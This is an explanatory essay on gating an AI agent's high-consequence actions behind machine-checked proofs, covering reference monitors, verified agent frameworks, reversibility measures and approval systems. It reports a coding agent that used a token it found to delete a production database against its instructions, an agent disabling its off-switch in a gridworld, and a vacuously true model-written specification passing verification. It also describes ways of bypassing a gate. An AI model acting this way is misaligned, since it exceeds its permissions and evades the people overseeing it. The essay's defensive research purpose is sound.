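# Requiring Formal Proof Only for an AI Agent's High-Consequence Actions

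## What the proposal is and where it comes from

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a payment service, a mail server or a command line. It uses a tool by making a tool call, a request that names the tool and supplies its arguments, such as an account number and an amount. Nobody can currently prove that such an agent behaves safely in everything it does. A more modest proposal is to leave conversation and minor actions unverified and require a machine-checked mathematical proof only before high-consequence actions, meaning those that could cause great harm or are impractical to undo.

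In one morning, an AI office assistant might explain the travel policy to a new employee, summarise a contract, pay a supplier £14,000, delete a database that looks like an unused copy, and send a warehouse robot down an aisle where someone is stacking shelves. A mistake about the travel policy would waste a few minutes of somebody's time, but the bank may be unable to recall the payment, the database may turn out to be the only copy, and the robot may hit the person in the aisle. Under the proposal, a gate, a component outside the model, lets the first two actions through without a proof and holds the other three until a valid proof accompanies them. Actions with the same checking requirement form a tier, and the simplest version has two tiers, one with proof and one without. If the assistant also sends email, those actions are hard to place in either tier, because most messages are trivial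 but one with the payroll file attached is not, and the two tool calls look almost alike.

### Why nobody has to trust the prover

A formal proof is a finite text in a precisely defined logical language, in which every line is either a stated assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. Since the rules are mechanical, a small program can check the text. The proof checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes up 300 lines of Python (Tegmark and Omohundro, *Provably safe systems*, 2023). Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with the length allowed. In his talk *Return of the Theorem* (2026), the programming-language designer Erik Meijer illustrates this difference with a Sudoku, which takes a search to solve but which anybody can check once it is completed.

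The difference matters for agents because the agent itself, or another model like it, will most likely write the proof, and the owner of the office assistant has no firm grounds for trusting either. He doesn't need to trust them, because the checker rejects bogus proofs and a valid proof establishes the theorem even if a badly behaved model wrote it. He still has to trust the checker, and to trust that the proved statement is the one he cares about. The second is usually the weaker point, since a flawless proof that a payment stays below £20,000 gives no protection against paying £14,000 to a fraudster.

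### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, sets out what a useful statement has to contain. It defines a family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which anyone can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can give either an absolute guarantee or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

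For the assistant's £14,000 payment, the world model could consist of the company's ledger, its approved suppliers, its open invoices, and a rule for how a transfer changes the balances. The specification could require that the money go to an approved supplier, against an open invoice, in the amount on that invoice. The verifier must establish that this transfer, made in this ledger, meets these conditions. Without the world model, the specification could restrict only the form of the request, such as requiring a positive amount and a well-formed account number, but the harm comes from the transfer's effects.

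Requiring proof for everything the assistant does fails first at the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people dispute the edge cases of "harm". Requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful replaces one problem with another, since nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a black-box model. An easily measured proxy for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but diverge from it once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

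The world model is no easier to build, because much of what an office assistant does takes effect through people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate; such a model would itself amount to a general AI. As a partial remedy, they propose listing a class of possible human behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for every one, which is safe but can rule out a great deal.

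Errors in the world model also accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality. When ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound is 99% for ten steps and about 37% for a thousand. Error still accumulates when actions are proved one at a time, as with a thousand separately proved payments. But selective proof can reduce ε, because a ledger is far easier to model correctly than an office full of people.

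Little in the research literature suggests that anyone has overcome these obstacles. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. They found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of a whole task, and they identify specification as the bottleneck. That negative finding depends on how thorough their search was, and when they repeated it in September 2026, they found ten eligible papers that the original search had missed. Still, the finding is what the 2024 paper would lead one to expect.

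Dalrymple and colleagues expected quick partial successes, such as verified sensors, geofencing and remote kill switches, to be feasible and useful even if the most ambitious versions of their programme proved impossible. Their scale of specifications runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 7 (everything humans might want, in all contexts). Hand-written rules for limited and tractable properties, such as the payment rule above, are at Level 3.

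### From untrusted programs to untrusted agents

The underlying arrangement is about thirty years old and comes from operating systems. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described how a kernel, the core program of an operating system, could accept a program from an untrusted source if it came with a proof of safety. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) worked out the method in more detail. The usual alternative was a digital signature, which shows who wrote a program. Necula thought this was weak because trusted people also make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith.

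In his scheme, the host, meaning the computer that will run the program, first publishes a safety policy. The producer compiles the program and constructs a proof that it obeys the policy. The host then uses the program to compute a logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees compliance, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula. The host therefore rejects most tampered programs and proofs, and any tampered program that still passes is also safe. The host must trust only the simple checking algorithm and the soundness of its own policy.

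Necula applied this to network packet filters and to hand-written machine code that extended a programming language's run-time system. He proved narrow properties, such as that the code reads only valid memory addresses. He also relied on reusing proofs. Once a producer has proved a program safe, the host can run it any number of times without further checks. Agents mostly can't reuse proofs this way. The assistant's payments differ from one another, so its builder must either obtain a proof for each tool call or prove a general result about payments once and check that it covers each call.

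Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, moved the proof from the program to the single request, which brings the idea much closer to a tool call. In their example, Alice wants to read a file on Bob's server. Bob starts from three assumptions: Charlie is a trusted certifier of keys, a certain key belongs to Charlie, and Alice "controls" the reading of the file, which in their logic means that if Alice asks to read it, Bob should let her. Alice sends a key certificate signed by Charlie, a request signed with her own key, and a proof. The proof shows that the certificate establishes the key as Alice's, that the request is therefore hers, and that, by the third assumption, she may read the file. Bob's server checks the signatures and each step of the proof, then grants the request.

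Appel and Felten chose a logic so expressive that no algorithm can find a proof of every true statement in it. This isn't a problem for the server, because the requester has to find the proof and the server only checks it. If the assistant takes Alice's place and an invoice replaces the file, the result resembles a gate for payments. But in their logic "read foo" is an atom without internal meaning. The logic contains nothing about what reading the file involves, even though Alice and Bob know. Her proof therefore shows that she has permission but doesn't cover the consequences, and a payment can be fully authorised and still ruinous. The world model in guaranteed safe AI has to fill this gap.

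Tegmark and Omohundro applied this arrangement to AI in 2023. They argue that even an inscrutable system can supply proofs that the actions it recommends are safe, and that people can check those proofs without deciding whether the system itself is trustworthy. They extend the idea to machinery with "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks an action against a formal specification before the action takes place. For example, a DNA synthesiser would not start, and a drone would not take off, without a proof of safety. The paper's subtitle describes provable safety as the only path to controllable general AI, a far stronger claim than is needed to justify requiring proof only for high-consequence actions.

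The part of their paper that matters most for the selective version is its order of priority. They would begin with key components of systems that carry existential risks: nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make those chips and the supply chains behind the factories. Omohundro was more direct in online discussion of the proposal, calling for rules for high-risk actions to be established at once and extended to other systems later. He expected the first ones to be digitally checkable versions of rules that people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories. The office assistant follows the same order of priority but with a much lower threshold, which is an unrecoverable payment rather than a catastrophe.

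The largest attempt to turn these ideas into a way of deploying AI came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis as revised in May 2026, the programme originally aimed to show frontier AI doing valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as intended uses.

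ARIA has since dropped that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected, so a dedicated £18 million effort to develop the machine-learning side no longer seemed worth its cost. Ammann, who has succeeded him as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. As of late 2026, the programme has £59 million in funding and builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million and whose aims include containing AI agents.

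The reasons for the change concern the pace of AI progress and the prospects of adoption, and none is a finding that a gatekeeper fails technically. As a result of the change, the best-funded effort in this line of work is no longer set up to demonstrate a gatekeeper in use. Anyone who wants to build one for an office assistant can expect better proof tools but has no large worked example to copy.

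### How much to prove

Views differ on how much of an agent's behaviour needs a proof. Meijer takes one extreme position, that an agent should take no action until a checker has established that it is safe. He discusses a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into agreeing to a price of $1. In his design, the agent writes its plan as a short logical program, the dealer writes its pricing rules in the same language, and a solver searches for any deal that the plan permits and the rules forbid. The plan runs only if the search finds none. Meijer argues that an unsafe action does more damage than the refusal of a safe one, and that the agent can easily generate another plan after a refusal.

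Dalrymple and colleagues are close to Meijer on coverage, since they require the verifier to approve every output. But the car example works because the dealer can write down a minimum price as a number. Meijer accepts that a business must formalise its rules before anyone can prove compliance with them. A business has no such rule to write for the assistant's advice to an employee who is thinking of resigning.

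At the other end, some would prove nothing and rely on training or human approval. Training can shape behaviour across situations that nobody has formalised. Dantas and colleagues note that such methods scale well but give no formal guarantee, and testing afterwards does not supply one. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users found ways round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Similarly, a person approving an agent's actions can recognise a suspicious invoice without a definition of "suspicious", but having to approve every step takes up their time and removes much of the point of having an agent.

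Selective proof lies between these. Its supporters can argue that writing specifications and world models takes a lot of work, which is easiest to justify where one mistake could do more harm than all the agent's small errors combined. The argument is strongest when the dangerous actions are also ones that people can specify. Payments are a good example, since a payment has a payee, an amount and an invoice. The email with the payroll file is also dangerous, but it is hard to capture in a rule.

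How well the scheme would serve the assistant's owner therefore depends on where the boundary between the tiers is, who sets it, and how much risk the proofs remove. If all email is in the unverified tier, the assistant can send the payroll file to an outsider without proving anything. If the agent decides which of its own actions are dangerous, a mistaken or manipulated agent can label deleting a database as routine cleanup. And if the worst outcomes happen through conversation, for example when the assistant persuades an employee to make the transfer by hand, even a perfect proof requirement on the assistant's own payments leaves most of the danger in place.

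## Routing every real-world effect through one gate

A proof requirement applies only to actions that must go through the gate. Suppose the gate controls the payment service, but the office assistant can also open the bank's website in a browser. The assistant can then send £14,000 without proving anything, however good the specification for payments is. So before sorting actions into tiers, the builder has to make sure that every real-world effect goes through the gate. Security engineers call this complete mediation.

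Agents make the condition harder to meet than ordinary programs do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the person who requested a task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. (A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as evidence of permission.) They want a check at every tool call, instead of a broad credential issued at the start that permits whatever the agent does afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources, they list enforcement at the moment of the call among the main unsolved problems.

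### The reference monitor

The idea of a single checkpoint goes back to the early 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. The threat was a malicious user who had legitimate access to the machine and could write programs on it. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

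A working reference monitor must meet three conditions. The system must always invoke it, because any program that bypasses the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny as the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can switch off the protection. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

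Anderson showed how a real system could fail all three. On a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor as the monitor didn't help, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Several teams had also broken into the system in penetration exercises, so it was not tamper-proof.

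Like the malicious user, an agent with a command line has legitimate access and can write and run programs. The report also covered a simpler case, a system that only answers database queries. Existing machines could run one with reasonable security if users had only the query facilities and could not use them for general programming. Even then, someone who built or maintained the software could have hidden a way around the controls. An assistant with six narrow tools is close to the query system, but adding a command line as a seventh tool lets it do general programming.

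### Listing effects instead of tools

A builder who sets out to cover everything will be tempted to go through the agent's tools by name. That list is long and keeps changing: Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. It is also the wrong list, because one tool can have many effects and several tools can have the same one. It is better to begin with what can change in the world and then look for every route to each change. For the office assistant, the start of such a list might look like this:

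| What changes | Routes the assistant might have |
|---|---|
| Money leaves the company | The payment service; the bank's website; a new account number in the supplier list, which misdirects the next routine payment; an order for more cloud servers |
| Data ceases to exist | A delete command; an overwritten file; a shorter retention period for backups |
| Information leaves the company | An email; a file upload; a web request with the data in its address |
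| A machine moves | A drive command to the warehouse robot; an edit to the map it steers by |
| Someone gains authority | A new access token; a new user account; an edit to the gate's own rules |

Several of these routes have harmless-sounding tool names. For example, "Update supplier record" can send next month's payment to a stranger. The last row matters most for the gate because an agent that can issue credentials or edit the rules can open any of the other routes.

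The list fails if the assistant has a general command line, because a command can do anything that the account running it can do. The gate receives only a call to one tool, "run command", with a line of text as its argument, and classifying that call would require predicting what an arbitrary program will do. The list also fails if the assistant can read a broad credential, such as a token that the cloud provider accepts, because it can then send requests straight to the provider without making a tool call for the gate to classify. The builder can deal with both problems by giving the assistant only narrow tools and keeping every credential inside the gate, so that a request from anywhere else arrives without one.

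### A machine-checked gate

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved, for a listed set of effects, that the gate in a small agent framework lets no forbidden one through. An agent framework is the software that receives a model's output and carries out the requested actions. To their knowledge, this is the first such proof. It is done once, for the gate itself, and is separate from any proof the gate may require for an individual payment.

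The method assumes nothing about how the model behaves. The framework accepts only typed actions, which are requests of a few fixed kinds with fixed fields, such as "pay" with a supplier, an invoice and an amount. The proof treats the model as a procedure with no body that may return any typed action, an approach verification specialists call "havoc". The proof therefore covers a well-trained model, a manipulated one and a random number generator, because it considers every action they could request.

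The policy then applies to what the framework does with a request. Each step starts in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, emits a boundary event *e* (an effect on the outside world, or a "nothing happened" event if the framework refuses) and ends in a state *s′*. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that is true or false of each step. The assistant's invoice rule, for instance, would allow a payment event only if *s* contains a matching open invoice. A request to pay a fraudster may still arrive, but the framework has to refuse it and emit the "nothing happened" event.

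The soundness theorem relates a simple abstract model of the framework, *M*, to a more detailed model of how it operates, *I*. Each has its own version of the policy, Π_M and Π_I. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Abstract safety: in *M*, every step satisfies Π_M, whatever sequence of actions the model emits.
- Refinement: *I* follows *M*. The two start in matching states. Whenever they are in matching states and *I* takes a step, *M* can take a step with the same action and a corresponding event, after which their states match again. And if *M*'s step satisfies Π_M, then *I*'s step satisfies Π_I.

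The two assumptions imply that every step of *I* satisfies Π_I, whatever the model does. Any run of *I* has a matching run of *M*, which we can build one step at a time using the same actions. The first assumption guarantees that every step in *M* is safe, and the second guarantees that the matching steps in *I* are then safe too.

So far this is a result about two mathematical models. A corollary extends it to the deployed system. If every externally visible effect of that system is represented by an event in *I*, then every such effect satisfies the policy. This condition is complete mediation again, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. No proof establishes it, so someone has to inspect the deployment to check whether it holds.

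They applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps. They wrote the models and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and compiled the verified code to Python. The framework accepts four kinds of action, and the policy requires the agent to read files only under a set folder, call only approved tools, and stop after a fixed number of steps. Dafny verified each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

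These rules are modest. The one for tools checks only whether a tool is on the list, not what its arguments are, so an approved payment tool could pay anybody. The file rule, as written in the paper's appendix, requires the path to start with the folder's name. That test would accept a path that starts in the folder and then leaves it with "..", unless another component resolves such paths first. The method allows stricter rules, including rules about arguments, but someone would have to write them.

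A rule can also pass verification without restricting anything. Moon and Varshney had language models write specifications and proofs from a fixed template, and one test case was an agent that retrieves and reads documents. The template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the models could see the agent's source code, they left the tool-call field empty. The rule required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, so it was true simply because no calls were recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three automated quality checks. When the models couldn't see the code, they recorded document reads as tool calls, so the rule applied to those reads.

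The guarantee still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct but that nobody has proved. For PocketFlow, it consists of the policy, the definitions that match the two models, the assumption that every effect passes through the framework, the small piece of code that turns the model's raw output into typed actions, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. It does not include the language model, its training or its prompts. The operating system and hardware are also outside the proof, and Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if something underneath fails. They note that sandboxes have flaws too, citing Copy Fail, a Linux kernel vulnerability that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

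This kind of gate can enforce any property that depends only on the action, its arguments, the event and the recorded state. Examples include approved payees, spending limits, permitted network addresses, protected databases and areas closed to the robot. It can't enforce truthfulness or prevent deception and manipulation, because those depend on what the assistant's words mean to a reader. For example, it can restrict who receives an email and which files are attached, but not what the assistant persuades the recipient to do.

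Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is right for actions that go through the framework, since the theorem covers every possible request. The argument is less reassuring for the corollary, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a route that the builder missed, and the theorem doesn't cover effects that take that route.

### The PocketOS deletion

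An agent found such a route on 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. It kept its production database, the live one that customers depended on, with the cloud provider Railway. Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

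By Crane's account, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent one request from the command line, and Railway deleted the production database in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

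The backups were lost too because, according to Crane, Railway kept them on the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but their bookings were gone. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token had the widest access Railway offers, and that the deletion took effect at once. It differs from Crane's account on token permissions and backups. Crane claims that nobody can restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, for one workspace or for one project and environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice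 obvious. Both could be partly right, since none of the tokens he lists is restricted to one operation, such as managing domains. He also writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps additional disaster copies offsite. Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery.

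Crane is still the only source for the task, the mismatch, the purpose of the token and the agent's written "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Even if he copied the confession exactly, a model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what led to it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Mediation failed regardless of the agent's reasons. Railway already had a safeguard, but it covered only one of two routes to the same effect. A volume deleted through the company's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a deletion through its programming interface, or API, was immediate. Railway staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explained that the 48-hour window didn't apply to API deletions.

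Crane says the agent at PocketOS also had instructions not to run destructive commands unasked, both in Cursor's system prompt and in his own project rules. Nothing outside the model enforced them. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics suggested he had allowed the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." The distinction doesn't matter for complete mediation, because an agent has whatever access it can reach, including through credentials left there for another purpose.

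Railway has since closed the gap between the two routes. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), volumes deleted through the API now also stay recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that the company also delays deleting backups and will reconsider how it presents the choice of token. The 48-hour wait seems to apply even when a customer wants to skip it. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a forum thread from August, a user asked Railway to remove a volume immediately, and its support bot answered that nobody could shorten the wait.

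That change makes deletion less dangerous but doesn't put a gate in front of it. Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". That is true only if the agent has no other route. If an old token is still on the disk, the agent can bypass the new service just as this one bypassed the website.

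### What an assessor can check

An assessor can begin with the credentials. She searches everything the agent can read, including configuration files, environment variables, old scripts and shared folders, and lists every key and token she finds. For each one, she checks with the issuing service which operations it permits, rather than relying on its label or on anyone's memory of why they created it. Then she marks those operations on the list of effects. If any credential allows a high-consequence effect without passing through the gate, the agent can use it to bypass the gate, whoever the credential belongs to. At PocketOS, this search would have found the domain token before the agent did.

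Next she starts from each effect and lists every route to it that the provider offers, such as a website, an API, a command-line program or a request to support staff. She checks that the same protection applies to all of them. If the plan relies on backups, she uses the most powerful credential the agent can reach to delete a test volume, then tries to restore it.

She should also attack the gate from inside the agent's environment. She can send a request directly to the bank or the cloud provider, try to edit the gate's rules, and switch the gate off to see whether actions stop or go through unchecked. A successful attack shows that the gate is flawed, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is secure. Anderson pointed out that when the teams the military hired to break into its computers failed, the security of the system was still unknown.

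If the gate comes with a proof, she can ask for a written description of its trusted base, including the size of each component and who reviewed it. She can also ask for one realistic action that each policy rule allows and one that it blocks. The document-reading agent's empty rule would have failed that test because no document the agent tried to read could have violated it.

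## Deciding which actions need a proof

The list of effects shows what the office assistant could change, but not which changes should require a proof. Two criteria are whether an action would do great harm and whether it would be hard to undo. Real tool calls raise others, such as how many people would be harmed and whether anyone could react in time. An action can meet one criterion and not another, so it helps to define each exactly.

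### Six criteria

- Irreversibility: nobody can restore what mattered about the earlier situation at acceptable cost.
- Worst loss: the largest loss the action could cause in the circumstances, including losses that follow later.
- People affected: the number of people who would bear part of that loss.
- Speed: whether the harm is complete before a person could notice and intervene.
- Third-party harm: whether the loss falls on people who neither chose to use the agent nor control it, like the drivers whose bookings vanished with the PocketOS database.
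- Uncertainty: how widely the possible effects differ, given the information available when the gate has to decide.

Irreversibility and worst loss are the easiest to confuse. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it, but most misdirected emails require no more than an apology. The owner of a leaked password can change it in a minute, but a stranger who used it first may have copied the whole customer database, and changing the password doesn't retrieve the copy. Similarly, the warehouse robot can drive back to where it started after hitting someone, but that doesn't undo the injury.

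So the loss from a wrong action has three parts: the harm done before anyone reverses it, the cost of reversing it, and whatever the reversal leaves behind. The six criteria then combine into one test. An action may go into the unverified tier only if its worst loss stays below a limit in every situation consistent with what the gate can check. Irreversibility and speed determine how much of the harm anyone can still prevent. More people affected usually means a larger total, and harm to third parties is a reason for a lower limit, because they never accepted the risk. Uncertainty adds to the situations that the test must cover. (How to set the limit in pounds is a separate question, on which banks have long experience.)

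Under this test, the builder can also make an action reversible instead of requiring a proof. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) describes a "rewind" feature from the security company Rubrik that takes snapshots of files, databases and configurations and can roll back an agent's changes to them. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi warned that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. Snapshots can therefore take some deletions out of the proof tier, but not payments.

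### Measuring reversibility

The most exact definitions of reversibility come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers wanted such a program to avoid needless damage without having to list every kind of damage in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily the agent can get from one state of the world, *x*, to another, *y*:

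R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

Here π is a way of behaving, N is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is 1, R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching *y*. When γ is 0.99, R is about 0.90 for a state ten steps away, so slow recoveries score lower than quick ones.

The simplest measure of damage is 1 − R(s; s′), where *s* is the current state and *s′* is a baseline to compare it with. Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability corrects this by averaging the loss of access over all states *z* in the set of states S:

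d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Suppose the assistant can delete files on a server but can't restore them, and let γ be 1. Each deletion halves the number of file combinations the assistant can still reach, so deleting *k* files gives a relative reachability penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The penalty is 0.5 for one file, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so it rises with the amount of damage but soon levels off. It is also the same for an old lunch menu as for the customer database. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by importance, but somebody has to supply the weights. The penalty is zero if the assistant can restore every file from a backup, or if the world model wrongly includes such a backup.

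The tests of these measures used gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushed it into a corner, where it would be stuck. Agents trained with the simple measure took that route whatever the baseline. Agents trained with relative reachability nearly always pushed the box somewhere it could be moved back from.

The measured effects of an action also depend on the baseline they are compared with. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoided both problems. But an action's effects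 may be delayed. A vase just placed on the belt is still whole, so the comparison has to simulate what happens next, with and without the action.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options in terms of goals instead of states. Their attainable utility preservation uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had:

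Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted total of auxiliary reward *i* that the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward is the task reward minus the scaled penalty. The auxiliary rewards can be random. In the gridworld experiments, five random ones were enough to prevent side effects, apparently because most goals depend on the same few options.

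Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which is useful for a gate that decides which actions need a proof. If the assistant issues itself a new access token, relative reachability assigns no penalty because no state has become unreachable. Attainable utility preservation does assign one, because the assistant can now achieve more than before.

It can still miss delayed effects. In one test, the agent would be switched off unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps, and the version that compared only one step ahead disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues explain this with an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it at once incurs a penalty of only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at the discount factor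 used in their experiments, 0.996. The remedy is again to simulate several steps ahead.

Neither measure is ready to classify an office assistant's tool calls. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. It also ignores how hard it is to return to an earlier state, so a database that someone could rebuild by hand from bank records would count as recoverable. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for anything already in motion, such as a moving robot. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling the coffee adds no penalty. Both groups designed their measures as training penalties that a large enough reward can outweigh, so that an agent asked for an omelette may break eggs. A gate has no reward to weigh against the damage,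 so it can use the measures only to decide when to require a proof.

Another approach is to learn reversibility from experience. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) introduced a classifier that needs no hand-written rules. As *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it, the classifier predicts whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse change. According to *Learning to Undo* (2025), it learns only from the agent's own history and can mislabel changes that the agent rarely makes, in either direction. It also applies a single threshold to every kind of action. *Learning to Undo* replaces the classifier with a running estimate for each action, based on the most recent transitions. A gate using either method would have the most data on routine actions and the least on high-consequence ones, such as deleting a production database, because these are probably rare.

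### When no small number of actions matters

The criteria so far apply to single actions, but the unverified tier as a whole also has to be tolerable. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. He wanted to isolate the research problem of finding a good objective to train AI systems on, but his definition also describes the condition that a tier in which nobody checks each action would have to meet.

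In the formal version, ρ is the largest difference in expected utility that a single decision can make, assuming that all later decisions are good. The latency *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what happened. The goal is to lose at most a constant multiple of ρk√T over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved system. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the allowed average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before correction, is small compared with everything at stake.

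Suppose the worst action in the unverified tier costs £50, and the assistant makes 200 calls before anyone can notice a fault and correct it. Then ρk is £10,000. The builder can reduce it by requiring a proof for the costliest actions or by noticing faults sooner. The builder has to move any action that could delete the production database out of the tier, because that action would break the condition by itself.

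Christiano also requires that the AI systems can't quickly corrupt the process that corrects them. An action that disables the company's monitoring therefore doesn't belong in the unverified tier either, even if it does no direct harm. He accepts that a low-stakes world can still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Preventing this requires limits on series of actions.

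### The same call, harmless or ruinous

A tool's name contains too little information to decide whether an action needs a proof, although a list of names is the easiest boundary to write. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes the command "make clean && make" after a user asks it to clear out old build files and recompile a program. A file in the project, the Makefile, defines what "clean" deletes. Depending on the project, that could be only files that the next build recreates, or it could be the source code and its entire history, and a gate that checks only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

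The system, Caper, runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment without network access, then runs the command in the container and records what it does. Caper condenses the recording into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any passwords or keys the command read. A separate language model reads the report along with the user's task and the conversation so far, then allows or blocks the command. If the model allows it, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

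Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems and 19.7% with no approval. For the second set, they hid a deletion or an overwrite inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of these 102 dangerous tasks had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. Caper also blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

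The safe twins show how much the recording contributed. Without the report, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of them. It blocked the same share when it predicted the effects from the command and the files involved instead of observing them, although harm fell to 3.9%. Strictness alone could reduce the harm, but only by stopping most of the harmless work. Each task was run only once, and no attacker in either set tried to detect the sandbox or delay the damage.

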